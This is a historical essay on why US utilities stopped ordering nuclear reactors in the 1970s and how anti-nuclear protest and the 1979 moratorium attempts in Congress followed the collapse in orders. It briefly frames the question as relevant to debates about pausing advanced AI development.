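# The Decline of US Anti-Nuclear-Power Activism After Reactor Orders Stopped

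## Why utilities stopped ordering reactors, 1973–1979

Opposition to nuclear power grew into a mass movement in the United States in the second half of the 1970s. Activists occupied building sites and held rallies, drawing their largest crowds after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Far fewer people turned out as the 1980s went on. Over the same years, utilities stopped ordering reactors. They signed their last orders in 1978, and more than thirty years passed without an order that led to a working plant. No national law forbade new reactors in that time, so the halt was a de facto moratorium.

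Reactor orders collapsed in 1975, when the anti-nuclear movement was still small, which casts doubt on the idea that activism declined because the movement had won. We need to know what caused the collapse to judge whether the halt in orders held without continued campaigning. That question also bears on present arguments about pausing development of the most capable AI systems, since a pause that lasts only while people campaign for it is much less valuable than one that holds by itself.

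### What an order committed a utility to

A reactor order is a utility's contract with a manufacturer, such as Westinghouse or General Electric, for a reactor and the equipment that uses its heat to make steam. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a government study of 100 abandoned reactors, treats the order as the point at which a utility committed itself to a plant. Announcing a plant cost nothing, and a utility that applied for a federal permit paid a $125,000 fee and could still withdraw. A utility could also cancel an order before or during construction, but it had to pay at least the cancellation fees in the contract and probably some of the manufacturer's costs.

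Federal regulators then had to approve the plant twice. The Atomic Energy Commission did this work until 1975, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took it over. A utility applied first for a construction permit, and citizen groups or governments could enter the case as intervenors, meaning parties with the right to contest it. With the permit in hand the utility built until the design was final, and only then applied for an operating licence. After that came testing, and last of all permission to run at full power. (The single combined licence that covers both stages came much later.)

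Victor Gilinsky, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission member, told The Christian Science Monitor in *The Promise Fades* (December 1981) that the two-step licensing process was a concession to the utilities. He said they applied for construction permits with designs 25 to 30 percent complete, and that when the agency had seen complete plans, it had issued a licence in six months. Engineers were therefore still designing a plant while crews were pouring its concrete, and a new safety rule could mean tearing out finished work.

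Utilities also generally had to finish a reactor before they could charge customers for it. Most American utilities were investor-owned local monopolies, so state commissions set their prices. Those prices covered running costs plus a return on the "rate base", the value of the plant that served customers. A reactor usually entered the rate base only once it was "used and useful", meaning that it produced electricity. Until then the company raised the money itself and recorded the financing cost as an "allowance for funds used during construction", which counted as profit but brought in no cash. The allowance rose from $0.1 billion of the $2.5 billion that investor-owned utilities earned in 1965 to $4.4 billion of $10.7 billion in 1980, when about two fifths of the industry's profit was money it still had to collect from customers.

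### Orders and cancellations year by year

The first boom in reactor orders began with a sales campaign. From 1963 to 1966, General Electric and Westinghouse offered "turnkey" contracts, under which the manufacturer built the whole plant at a fixed price and handed it over ready to run (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978, *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*). General Electric's price for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, $132 per kilowatt of capacity, made nuclear power cheaper than coal at that site. The manufacturers lost money on these contracts, and General Electric stopped offering them in June 1966, but orders still soared to 20 that year and 29 the next. Orders fell to a low in 1969, then rose again in a second, larger wave.

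The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* has the official yearly series, starting with the first order in 1953. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 31 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 19 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | −9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
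| 1977 | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | −11 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | −18 |

Other tallies assign some orders and cancellations differently. Montgomery and Quirk counted 37 orders in 1973 and 33 in 1974. They counted 6 cancellations in 1975 and 10 in 1976, while the official series has 13 and 1. In both counts, orders fell to 4 in 1975 and 3 in 1976, and cancellations over those two years outnumbered new orders.

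An activist wrote in 1980 that utilities had ordered 13 reactors since the start of 1974. The correct number is 41, and 13 is the count from the start of 1975. The error matters a little because it dates the collapse in orders to 1974, when utilities still ordered 28 reactors.

Utilities' trouble with reactors became public in 1974. They deferred about half of all their nuclear projects in the second half of that year, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's 1974 industry report, which is quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The commission attributed the deferrals to worsening finances and lower demand forecasts.

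Utilities placed their last two reactor orders in 1978, but the last order that led to a working plant came earlier. Histories of the industry generally date it to 1973, the peak year for orders, which would mean that none of the 41 reactors ordered from 1974 onward ever operated. Yearly order totals cannot confirm that date because they do not track individual reactors from contract to completion.

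*Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Koomey 2013) concludes that it was not. Koomey and Nathan Hultman found in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The official series gives a similar share, with 53 of 124 cancellations (43 percent) by the end of 1978. This is limited evidence on its own, because most cancellations came after the accident and could be blamed on it. Orders are better evidence. Utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37 from 1975 through 1978, so there was hardly any ordering left for the accident to stop.

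### Demand and money

The Energy Information Administration examined why utilities cancelled 100 reactors between 1972 and 1982. Slower growth in electricity demand was the most common reason, cited for 52 of them, followed by financing trouble for 44, changing regulation for 38, a lost cost advantage over other fuels for 18, and a state's refusal to issue a certificate for 6. Most cancellations had two or more reasons, so the numbers add up to more than 100.

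The stated reasons for abandoning plants also need care because the study took them from the written decisions of state commissions in the expensive cases and from the utilities themselves in the rest. A utility that wanted to charge customers for an abandoned plant had to persuade its commission that it had spent the money prudently, and blaming an unforeseeable fall in demand was a better defense than admitting it had misjudged the cost. The study therefore tested each reason against figures for the whole industry.

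Utilities stopped ordering reactors partly because they expected demand for electricity to grow more slowly. Between 1966 and 1972, the regional planning councils forecast that peak load would grow by around 7 percent a year or more, a rate that would double the need for power stations in about ten years. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 then pushed up fuel prices, electricity prices rose in turn, and the economy slowed. Forecasts fell in almost every later year. In the Southeast, the councils had forecast growth of 10.8 percent a year for 1972–1977, but they forecast only 2.8 percent a year for 1982–1991. Utilities that had ordered reactors to meet the earlier forecasts no longer needed them.

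A utility that needed a plant later could often delay it instead of cancelling. In regions that burned a lot of oil and gas, a new reactor could pay for itself by replacing expensive fuel, even if demand did not grow. Falling demand is therefore a better explanation for why utilities stopped ordering reactors than for why they cancelled contracts they already had.

Utilities came to depend more on outside capital as borrowing became more expensive. Investor-owned utilities raised 30 percent of their capital from outside in 1965 and 53 percent in 1980, while the interest rate on newly issued A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7 to 13.4 percent. The credit-rating agency Moody's had rated 89 percent of a sample of 73 utilities above Baa, a grade low enough to keep many institutions from buying the bonds. By 1980 only 37 percent were rated above it. Selling shares instead was no better, because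 utility stock traded at 0.7 times the book value of the companies' assets, so every new share diluted the existing owners' holdings. Managers therefore had good reason to invest as little as they could while maintaining service.

Cancelling a reactor could also bring in cash, which delaying it did not. The most common arrangement let a utility recover an abandoned plant's cost from customers over about ten years, without any return on the unpaid balance. The Energy Information Administration estimated that investors bore roughly a third of the loss under this arrangement, and customers and taxpayers bore the rest. Some states allowed no recovery. Where recovery was allowed, a utility short of money could be better off collecting monthly payments for a cancelled reactor than continuing with one that would bring in nothing for another decade.

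The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, had no trouble raising capital and had one of the most ambitious reactor programmes in the country. It still cancelled four reactors in 1982, citing lower growth in demand, and could not justify finishing at least four more. A utility could therefore cancel reactors without lacking capital, although a lack of capital clearly hastened many cancellations. Investor-owned companies accounted for 88 of the 100 cancellations.

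### Construction cost and the regulatory ratchet

A serious weakness of demand and interest rates as explanations is that they should have hurt every kind of power station. Between 1972 and 1982 utilities cancelled 39 fossil-fuel units with about 23,000 megawatts of capacity, and nuclear units with almost 110,000 megawatts. The Energy Information Administration attributes the difference to nuclear plants taking longer to build, costing 30 to 100 percent more than coal plants, and having less predictable costs. That is surely right, but it doesn't explain why nuclear plants were so slow to build and so expensive.

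Those who blame regulation start with the rise in reactor costs. The economists Montgomery and Quirk compiled federal figures showing that reactors entering service in 1972 had cost an average of $217 per kilowatt, and those entering service in 1976 had cost $560. They excluded the years before 1972, when manufacturers' fixed prices hid the true cost. Nuclear costs still rose much faster than general prices and faster than construction prices, so Montgomery and Quirk looked for a cause specific to the industry. For the years up to 1970, they mostly blamed bottlenecks, as manufacturers, builders and licensing staff struggled with a rush of orders. For the years after 1970, they put the most weight on the environmental reviews, antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards that intervenors had brought into licensing.

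The best known of these changes came from a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to prepare a full environmental statement as part of licensing, comparing the plant with its alternatives. Requirements multiplied after that, and some applied to plants already under construction or already running.

Critics of the regulators call this pattern a ratchet. They argue that rules are easy to add and hard to remove because an official who drops a requirement takes the blame if something later breaks, but gets no credit for the money saved. Each rule may look reasonable when the agency adopts it, but together they keep costs rising, and a plant that takes ten years to build has to meet the new rules adopted during that time.

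Safety standards accumulated through the 1970s, and utilities named changing regulation as a reason for 38 of the 100 cancellations, though never as the only reason. It is harder to establish that the rules were added without much regard to need. According to the Energy Information Administration, many of them answered real defects that came to light as larger reactors entered service. Such defects are to be expected in an industry that moved within about a decade from small units to units of 1,000 megawatts and more. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1981 that several studies had attributed more of the construction delay to labour and material problems than to licensing. Yet even Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry, agreed that the time it took to build a plant could be cut by two years.

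Defenders of regulation can also point to timing. The Calvert Cliffs ruling came in 1971, and utilities then ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and 42 in 1973, more than in any other years on record. Orders fell only after the oil embargo, which suggests that tighter licensing was not decisive by itself. But a utility ordering in 1973 did not yet know what the new rules would cost it. The average reported cost of a finished reactor rose from $240 per kilowatt that year to $329 in 1974 and $428 in 1975, just as demand collapsed. The order numbers alone therefore cannot separate the effect of regulation from that of falling demand. Montgomery and Quirk did not try to separate them statistically either. They had few plants to compare, each with its own site problems, so they ranked the causes by their own well-informed judgment of the history.

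### Why the causes multiply

There is a reason in the arithmetic why nobody has been able to give each cause its share. Take an invented plant that costs $1 billion in labour and materials, which the utility pays in equal amounts at the end of each year of construction. It borrows every payment and adds the interest to the debt until the plant opens. With *n* years of building and an interest rate *r*, the debt on opening day is

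(1 billion ÷ *n*) × ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1) ÷ *r*

The invented figures come out as follows:

| Years of building | 8% interest | 14% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1.22 billion | $1.42 billion |
| 12 | $1.58 billion | $2.27 billion |

The plant is the same in all four cases. Doubling the schedule alone adds about $0.36 billion, and raising the interest rate alone adds about $0.20 billion. Doing both adds $1.05 billion, about half a billion more than the two separate increases combined. A year's delay that was a nuisance in 1968 could therefore be ruinous in 1980, whether it came from a new rule, a strike, a late shipment of valves or a utility's own decision to slow down because demand had dropped.

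The example overstates the change because part of a 14 percent interest rate only makes up for inflation. The $2.27 billion would be in dollars worth less than those in the $1.22 billion. But a company that could not charge customers for the plant until it opened still had to find the cash in the meantime.

Uncertainty also discouraged orders. In a study reported by The Christian Science Monitor, Graham Allison of Harvard described a "director's dilemma", in which a utility's director needs a new plant and a reactor would produce electricity 30 percent more cheaply than coal. A reactor ordered in 1981 would cost more than $3 billion and start up in 1993. By then the country would have had two or three new presidents and six or seven Congresses, any of which might change the rules, and another accident might shut the whole industry down. A prudent director would therefore choose coal. Allison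 wrote after Three Mile Island, but most of his reasoning also applies to the years before it, because construction times were already long and costs already unpredictable when orders dried up in 1975.

### Local opposition

Opposition to reactors is recorded from the first year of cancellations, 1972. Utilities dropped seven reactors that year, including Bell Station in upstate New York, where residents feared that its warm waste water would damage Cayuga Lake, and Consolidated Edison's two Verplanck reactors on the Hudson, where environmentalists fought the use of the river for cooling. After that, such disputes were seldom a stated reason for cancellation, and when they were, other reasons were usually given too. *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* adds that conservationists, consumer groups and coal interests could all press a state to refuse its certificate, but refusals account for only six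 of the 100 cancellations. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a federal audit of power stations of every kind, listed doubts about the "acceptability and future of nuclear power" among its five main reasons, along with demand, finance and slow regulation.

Devanney, a writer who favours nuclear power, goes further and assigns the protesters almost no blame. He writes that reactors were already uneconomic by 1975, that organized opposition to nuclear power as such began only in the mid-1970s, and that polls through 1978 found Americans two to one in favour of building plants. He calls the protesters "late to the party". His dates for the orders match the official series, and as a supporter of the industry he has no evident motive to excuse its opponents.

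His argument is stronger against the crowds than against the intervenors, who were in the hearing rooms years earlier. If Montgomery and Quirk are right about costs after 1970, a small number of lawyers, scientists and residents did more to make reactors unaffordable than the tens of thousands who marched later. They would have done it through rules, which stay in force after the people who asked for them stop campaigning. But that influence, however large, did not stop utilities from ordering 80 reactors in 1972 and 1973. It took a fall in demand and higher borrowing costs to stop the orders.

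Legal and technical opposition to nuclear power came before the collapse in reactor orders and may have contributed to it by raising costs. The mass movement came after the collapse. When the reactor at Three Mile Island overheated on 28 March 1979, utilities had ordered only 13 reactors in more than four years. None of the 13 would ever run, and utilities had placed their last order in 1978.

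## Mass protest before and after Three Mile Island, 1976–1980

### From the hearing room to the building site

Before 1976, opponents of a particular reactor usually fought it through official channels, by intervening in its licensing case or campaigning for a local vote. Del Pero's history of the Three Mile Island accident and its politics, *‘We Are All Harrisburg’* (2015), traces this opposition to the late 1950s, when residents of Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, began a campaign that kept a plant off their harbour. Early opponents worried mainly about scenery and the warm water that reactors discharge. In 1970 voters in Eugene, Oregon, imposed a four-year delay on a proposed plant, and in 1974 even the Sierra Club, a cautious conservation group, called for a moratorium.

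Intervenors' success in postponing plants is well documented. Del Pero also credits them with often getting plants cancelled, but "often" is generous, since utilities and state commissions seldom gave local disputes as a reason for cancelling. More commonly, the intervenors lost and the utility got its permit late and at greater cost. Residents who still wanted to stop a plant after losing the hearing had to give up or try something else.

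Public Service Company of New Hampshire wanted to build two reactors at Seabrook, on the state's coast about 40 miles north of Boston. Local groups contested the plant in the licensing case, and the town's residents voted against it in March 1976, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted the construction permit that summer. In July, opponents from around New England founded the Clamshell Alliance, with a statement committing it to direct action, meaning site occupations and similar protests in which participants accept arrest.

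Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, a memoir by a member of its coordinating committee, reports that police arrested 18 people for occupying the Seabrook site on 1 August 1976, 180 three weeks later, and 1,415 (1,414 in many histories) on 30 April 1977, when about 2,000 people walked onto the site after the alliance had spent eight months preparing. The state held the protesters in National Guard armouries and did not release the last 550 or so until 13 May, which kept Seabrook in the national news for two weeks. Their detention also brought together hundreds of activists from different towns. Arnie Alpert, in Waging Nonviolence's *45 years after Three Mile Island, we need a ‘No Nukes’ comeback*, recalls meeting a fellow prisoner there who later worked beside him in the Clamshell office.

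Clamshell had almost no central staff to organize an occupation on that scale. Its basic unit was the affinity group, a small team, often from one town or college, that trained together in nonviolence and stayed together on the site and in custody. Local organizations across New England formed the next level, and each area with enough activists sent a representative, called a "spoke", to the coordinating committee. The committee decided by consensus. It sent each proposal to the local groups, the spokes brought back their groups' views, and it acted only when no one would block the result. Under this arrangement, police could not stop an action by arresting a leader, and people were less likely to panic because they were among friends. But decisions were slow, and a determined minority could stall them.

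In 1978 the procedure worked at first and then failed. Clamshell had planned another occupation for 24 June. New Hampshire's attorney general, Thomas Rath, offered through the press to let the alliance hold a legal rally on the site if it called the occupation off. The spokes took the offer to their local groups, which turned it down, and the committee refused it. Then all but one of the neighbouring landowners who had agreed to let protesters gather on their property backed out, fearing violence. At an emergency meeting the spokes accepted Rath's terms, this time without consulting most of the people they represented. The committee member defends the decision but concedes that it was undemocratic, and the quarrel over it later split the alliance.

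The rally went smoothly. By Clamshell's count 18,000 people came, more than at any earlier American protest against nuclear power, and they left after two days as agreed. The alliance had been telling the public that each occupation would be ten times the size of the last. Arrests had grown exactly tenfold from the first occupation to the second and nearly eightfold from the second to the third, so another increase like the last would have meant more than 11,000 arrests. Nobody knows whether that many people would have accepted jail. The committee member came to see the tenfold rule as a publicity line that activists had started to believe.

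Activists elsewhere copied the structure, and often the habit of naming a group after local wildlife. The Abalone Alliance formed in California to oppose the Diablo Canyon plant, near an earthquake fault. Police arrested 47 of its members there in August 1977 and 487 a year later, a growth rate similar to Seabrook's. The Shad Alliance linked groups in New York City, on Long Island and along the Hudson to oppose the Indian Point and Shoreham plants. Other groups included the Crabshell Alliance in Washington State and the Catfish Alliance in the South. None of them answered to a national office, and each opposed plants near its members, so the movement could spread quickly wherever there was a plant to oppose.

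### Why the movement came after the orders stopped

When police made the first arrests at Seabrook, utilities had been ordering almost no reactors for a year and a half. The movement to stop nuclear power was growing as the industry's new business disappeared. According to Adair (2001), in *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power*, the industry's troubles caused the movement's growth. Changes in energy and financial markets in the early 1970s threatened the industry, and its supporters in business and government defended it politically. In Adair's account, this defence showed who held power over energy decisions, which gave people in many places a visible target and a shared sense of injustice at the same time.

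Adair presents this as a revision of political-process theory, the sociological view that movements arise when the political system opens up and offers challengers an opportunity. In Adair's account, protest depended instead on a "political condensation", in which power that had been diffuse and taken for granted gathered in one place where people could see it and object. Seabrook is the model case because the industry's defence was most visible there and because Clamshell began the protest movement.

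The dates fit the first part of the argument well, since Clamshell formed in the year after orders collapsed. The timing of the political defence also roughly fits. President Nixon announced a large expansion of nuclear power after the 1973 oil embargo, and in 1975 President Ford set a goal of at least 200 operating plants within a decade, although utilities had by then deferred or cancelled many of their projects. New Hampshire's governor, Meldrim Thomson, was strongly pro-nuclear. A federal permit for a plant that the town had just voted against is a good example of what Adair means by a visible target.

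It is harder to show that the defence produced the protest. The Vietnam War ended in 1975 and left thousands of experienced organizers without a cause. The same year, protesters in Wyhl, West Germany, occupied a reactor site and stopped construction, and Clamshell's founders knew about it. Either development could explain a movement that started in 1976, so the dates don't show whether Adair's explanation is the right one. The federal defence also weakened shortly before the largest occupation, which is a problem for Adair's theory. Jimmy Carter, whom Del Pero calls possibly the least pro-nuclear president ever, took office in January 1977, three months before that occupation. Someone who accepts Adair's view could reply that the protesters at Seabrook faced Governor Thomson's defence, which included locking up 1,400 people for trespass.

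Opposition in Kern County, California, fits Adair's account less well. Seventy percent of voters in Kern, one of the state's most conservative counties, rejected a nuclear project that Los Angeles wanted to build. Del Pero, following the historian Thomas Wellock, describes an alliance of large farmers and environmentalists who resented the city. That resentment seems to have been enough, without any national campaign on the industry's behalf.

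Protest could also grow after orders had stopped because utilities took years to get from a contract to a building site. Many of the plants ordered during the boom only began construction in the second half of the 1970s. Local residents were much more likely to notice a construction site than a utility's contract with Westinghouse. People living near Seabrook in 1977 could see nuclear power expanding, regardless of how many new reactors utilities were ordering.

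On either account, the people who joined the movement were fighting plants that utilities had already ordered, so they did not see the collapse in orders as a victory. Those plants remained targets until their owners finished or abandoned them.

### The accident and the crowds of 1979

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators failed at the second reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The emergency pumps started but delivered no water, because maintenance workers had left two valves closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open, letting cooling water drain out. Operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

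The first report to the House, in the Congressional Record (1979) for that day, mentioned a six-member federal team on its way to the site and an official who called the accident the worst in the history of commercial nuclear power. Over the following days the company played down the danger, officials contradicted one another, and a possible hydrogen explosion caused a scare. The authorities advised about 3,500 people to leave, but around 150,000 did. Most later studies found little or no effect on nearby residents' health, though a few researchers dispute this.

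Pennsylvania had only a weak anti-nuclear movement before the accident. A small group, the Harrisburg Center for Peace and Justice, had decided on 27 March, hours before the pumps failed, to ask the state for data on the plant's routine emissions. Clamshell, by contrast, had a reputation and an office, where Alpert was working when reporters from around the world began calling for comment. One wire story, as he remembers it, set him against Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, who was appearing in advertisements defending nuclear power.

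Existing alliances could therefore mobilize alarmed people within weeks. On 6 May a coalition of groups held a march and rally in Washington, where Governor Jerry Brown of California spoke. Newspapers put the crowd at about 65,000, and the organizers claimed considerably more. On 3 June the Shad Alliance led a march on the unfinished Shoreham plant on Long Island, with estimates of 15,000 to 18,000 people. About 500 climbed the fence, and police made 571 arrests. In September Musicians United for Safe Energy, a group of performers that included Jackson Browne and Bonnie Raitt, put on five nights of concerts at Madison Square Garden. Newspapers reported that nearly 200,000 people attended a free rally at the southern end of Manhattan on the last day, 23 September.

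These figures are rough because the rallies had no ticket sales to count, and both organizers and police had reasons to skew their estimates. But the differences between years are far larger than any likely error. The table lists each year's largest protest alongside the official count of reactor orders.

| Year | Reactor orders | Largest protest against nuclear power | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
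| 1975 | 4 | Local opposition only | – |
| 1976 | 3 | Second Seabrook occupation | 180 arrests |
| 1977 | 4 | Third Seabrook occupation | 2,000 |
| 1978 | 2 | Legal rally at Seabrook | 18,000 |
| 1979 | 0 | New York rally | nearly 200,000 |

Crowds grew roughly tenfold a year while reactor orders fell from almost none to none. The Three Mile Island accident must explain much of the last increase in crowds, but the earlier increases came before it. No protest in 1979 led to as many arrests as Seabrook had in April 1977. The nearest was an October sit-in at the New York Stock Exchange, with a little over 1,000. The accident drew many people to legal afternoon rallies, some of them to hear famous musicians, but far fewer who would train for weeks and go to jail. Those who came only for the afternoon had no affinity group to return to, so the movement could easily lose them.

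Fear of radiation was a major reason people joined the protests. Del Pero quotes residents around Harrisburg who said they had thought of Hiroshima, and who found radiation harder to bear than a flood because they could not see it. Experts insisted that a reactor could not explode like a bomb, but Del Pero thinks the accident still merged weapons and power stations into a single fear in the public mind. "We are all Harrisburg" became a slogan at demonstrations in the United States and Europe. The merged fear helps explain why so many people joined so quickly, and a campaign about weapons could later appeal to it too.

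### What the accident did to public opinion

Support for building more nuclear plants fell after the Three Mile Island accident, but supporters still slightly outnumbered opponents. When CBS News and The New York Times polled Americans in July 1977, 69 percent approved of building more plants and 21 percent disapproved. When they asked again in April 1979, days after the accident, 46 percent approved and 41 percent disapproved.

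The April poll and the press of the time do not support Alpert's more sweeping recollection that after Three Mile Island everyone from Wall Street to Congress to ordinary voters understood that the industry's promises were a fraud. Del Pero found that hardly any commentators outside left-wing magazines and environmental publications called for or predicted an end to nuclear power. The Wall Street Journal stressed that nobody had been hurt. A Washington Post columnist compared the accident to the sinking of the Titanic, which had not stopped people from crossing the Atlantic by ship.

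The shift in opinion lasted, however. Support recovered somewhat later in 1979, but by the early 1980s most national surveys found more people against new plants than for them, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident increased opposition further. Protest turnout fell over the same years. People who had turned against nuclear power in 1979 could keep that view without attending another meeting. Such opposition does little to stop a plant under construction, but it gives a utility one more reason not to propose a new one.

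### The attempt at a national moratorium

The accident also gave opponents their best chance to make the halt in reactor orders official through a legal moratorium, a statute or ballot measure that forbids new reactors. In 1979, members of Congress tried to enact a short one through the annual bill authorizing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget.

Opponents of nuclear power had early success in Congress. In May 1979 the House Interior Committee voted 23 to 7 for a six-month ban on construction permits, sponsored by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Markey said the ban would hold up six reactors in four states, including the two planned at Pebble Springs in Oregon, according to *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants*, a newspaper report from that month on Papers Past. The committee also adopted a measure to keep some finished reactors from starting up. House Speaker Thomas O'Neill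 said he would be very surprised if the moratorium did not pass.

The second measure concerned evacuation. Many states, including Pennsylvania, had no federally approved plan for moving people away from a damaged reactor. The Harvard Crimson reported that Senator Gary Hart of Colorado told a Senate committee it was an anomaly to run a reactor without an emergency plan. The committee adopted his proposal to close plants in states without approved plans. When the bill reached the Senate floor on 16 July, Bennett Johnston of Louisiana objected that this amounted to a moratorium, according to the Congressional Record. Governor Brown had said the night before that he wanted no nuclear plants in California or anywhere else in the country, and Johnston argued that a governor like him could shut a reactor by failing to submit an acceptable plan. Johnston wanted the commission to write an interim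 plan in such cases so that the plant could keep running.

Hart denied that his proposal was a moratorium in disguise. He said the issue was whether a reactor should run when nobody had worked out how to evacuate the people around it. Alan Simpson, a Wyoming Republican who disliked Brown's politics as much as Johnston did, sided with Hart because he did not want the federal government doing a state's emergency planning. Johnston's worry proved reasonable, as New York and Massachusetts later withheld cooperation on evacuation plans to obstruct Shoreham and Seabrook.

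The next day, the Senate rejected an outright moratorium. Hart and Edward Kennedy had proposed six months without new construction permits, starting in January 1980. The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that scores members of Congress on environmental votes, gives the result as 35 to 57 in its *1979 Scorecard Vote* (1979) and 34 to 57 in *Nuclear Power* (1979), another page on the same vote. The second page accounts for only 98 senators, so it may be missing a vote.

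Markey's amendment reached the House floor on 29 November, a month after a presidential commission under John Kemeny had published a harsh report on the accident and the regulators. Markey argued that the government should grant no permits until it had made the commission's recommended reforms. The commission had not itself recommended a halt, and the Carter administration opposed the amendment. It failed by 135 to 254, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979).

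The table lists the two defeats with other votes on nuclear safety. The June evacuation vote comes from the League's *Emergency Evacuation Plans for Nuclear Plants* (1979), and the safety-reporting vote from its *Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1979). The last row comes from *97th Congress > House > Vote 277* in the roll-call database Voteview. The shares are calculated from the votes cast.

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour |
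|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 1979 | House | No operating licences in states without an approved evacuation plan | 147 | 235 | 38% |
| 17 July 1979 | Senate | Six months without construction permits | 35 | 57 | 38% |
| 29 November 1979 | House | Report to Congress on which reactors met which safety rules | 217 | 161 | 57% |
| 29 November 1979 | House | Six months without construction permits | 135 | 254 | 35% |
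| 5 November 1981 | House | No temporary operating licences before hearings are complete | 90 | 304 | 23% |

Congress was willing to make the regulators report on safety, but no proposal to delay plants won more than about 40 percent of the vote, even in the year of the accident. The drop to 23 percent in 1981 suggests that the opportunity to delay plants had passed, though the votes are only loosely comparable because the 1981 vote was on a different question and in a more conservative House. Members disagreed little about the commission itself. The Senate passed the authorization bill 97 to 1 on the day it rejected the moratorium (Voteview, *96th Congress > Senate > Vote 178*), and the House accepted the final version 386 to 9 the following June (Voteview, *96th Congress > House > Vote 951*).

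The proposal had won 23 to 7 in committee but lost badly on the floor, probably in part because the Interior Committee attracted members who cared about conservation. The politics of energy also changed over the summer. Drivers were queuing for gasoline after the Iranian revolution cut oil supplies, and the Senate debate opened the day after Carter addressed the nation on the energy crisis. Johnston told the Senate that the need for energy was too serious for delays of this kind. The vote also seemed less urgent because, as the League acknowledged, the commission had already stopped granting construction permits on its own, which made the amendment partly symbolic. The amendment did not apply to plants under construction and would have affected six to eight plants at most.

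Even if the proposal had become law, its six-month delay would have been modest compared with the years a utility needed to plan and build a reactor. Utilities also had other reasons to hesitate. The owners of Pebble Springs never built the plant, even though Congress declined to delay it.

### The licensing pause and Maine's vote

The commission's halt was the only official nationwide stop that took effect, and it was temporary. After the accident the commission stopped issuing new licences and construction permits while its staff worked out what had gone wrong and what to require of other plants. In February 1980 it began allowing finished reactors to load fuel and test at low power again. In August, after a pause of about 17 months in full-power licensing, it granted a full-power licence to the second reactor at North Anna in Virginia. It licensed more than forty other reactors over the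 rest of the decade.

Protest neither ended nor extended the licensing pause. The agency had stopped because it needed time to write new requirements, and it started again once it judged that it had written enough of them. Utilities with nearly finished plants pressed hard for their licences because delay was costly. Nobody pressed for construction permits in the same way, because hardly any utility still wanted one. Licensing of nearly finished plants resumed within a year and a half, but utilities did not order new reactors again for decades.

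Opponents in Maine went further than Markey and tried to close a working plant. On 23 September 1980, exactly a year after the New York rally, the state's voters rejected a ban on generating electricity by nuclear fission by about 59 percent to 41. The ban would have shut Maine Yankee, the state's only reactor. The plant's supporters had organized as Citizens for Maine Yankee. Their chairman, Annette Stevens, had written to Carter in June 1979 to protest against a ten-week shutdown ordered by federal regulators. She warned him that Japan was building reactors while Americans put up roadblocks.

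Disapproval of new plants had risen to about the same level, 41 percent, in the national poll of April 1979. But Maine's question was harder for opponents to win, because a voter who opposed new reactors might still want to keep one that was already supplying the state with electricity.

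## Where the activists and their organizations went, 1978–1986

### Clamshell's organizers in February 1978

Some of the people who had built the movement against nuclear power decided they were losing long before it drew its largest crowd in September 1979. In February 1978 Bill Moyer, a nonviolence trainer who had worked on Martin Luther King's Poor People's Campaign, went to a strategy conference with 45 Clamshell organizers. He expected them to be proud of themselves, because less than ten months had passed since the 1,414 arrests at Seabrook and groups modelled on Clamshell were forming across the country. Moyer (1987) recalls in *The Movement Action Plan* that they arrived "with heads bowed, dispirited, and depressed".

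They told him that two years of work had been in vain, because crews were still building the plant. Some said members were exhausted and leaving. Others wanted more militant tactics, even guerrilla ones. None of them thought they could find more than a fraction of the people needed for that year's occupation.

The organizers were too pessimistic about recruitment. *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey 1986), an ethnographic study of the alliance, reports that more than 5,000 people had finished the required training by May. That was well short of the tenfold increase Clamshell had promised the public, but more than three times the number of arrests in 1977. The organizers' morale had collapsed while recruitment was still rising, more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

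### Moyer's eight stages

Moyer stayed up most of that night preparing a talk to change their minds. The next morning he told them that they had done what successful movements do in their early years, and that the next step was to win over a majority of the public. He later developed the talk into an eight-stage model and applied it to the opposition to nuclear power. The table gives his dates, which he published in 1987, so those after that year are forecasts.

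| Stage | What happens | Moyer's dates for nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal times | Few people notice the problem | 1940s–1960s |
| 2. Prove the failure of institutions | Opponents go through hearings and courts, and mostly lose | 1970–1974 |
| 3. Ripening conditions | Local groups multiply | 1975–1976 |
| 4. Take-off | A dramatic event sets off protests around the country | 1977–1978 |
| 5. Identity crisis of powerlessness | Activists conclude that they have failed | 1978 onward |
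| 6. Majority public support | Opponents win over the public through local organizing and ordinary politics | 1979–1992 |
| 7. Success | Policy changes, suddenly or by attrition | 1993 onward |
| 8. Continuing the struggle | Activists defend what they won and take up other demands | Through 2025 |

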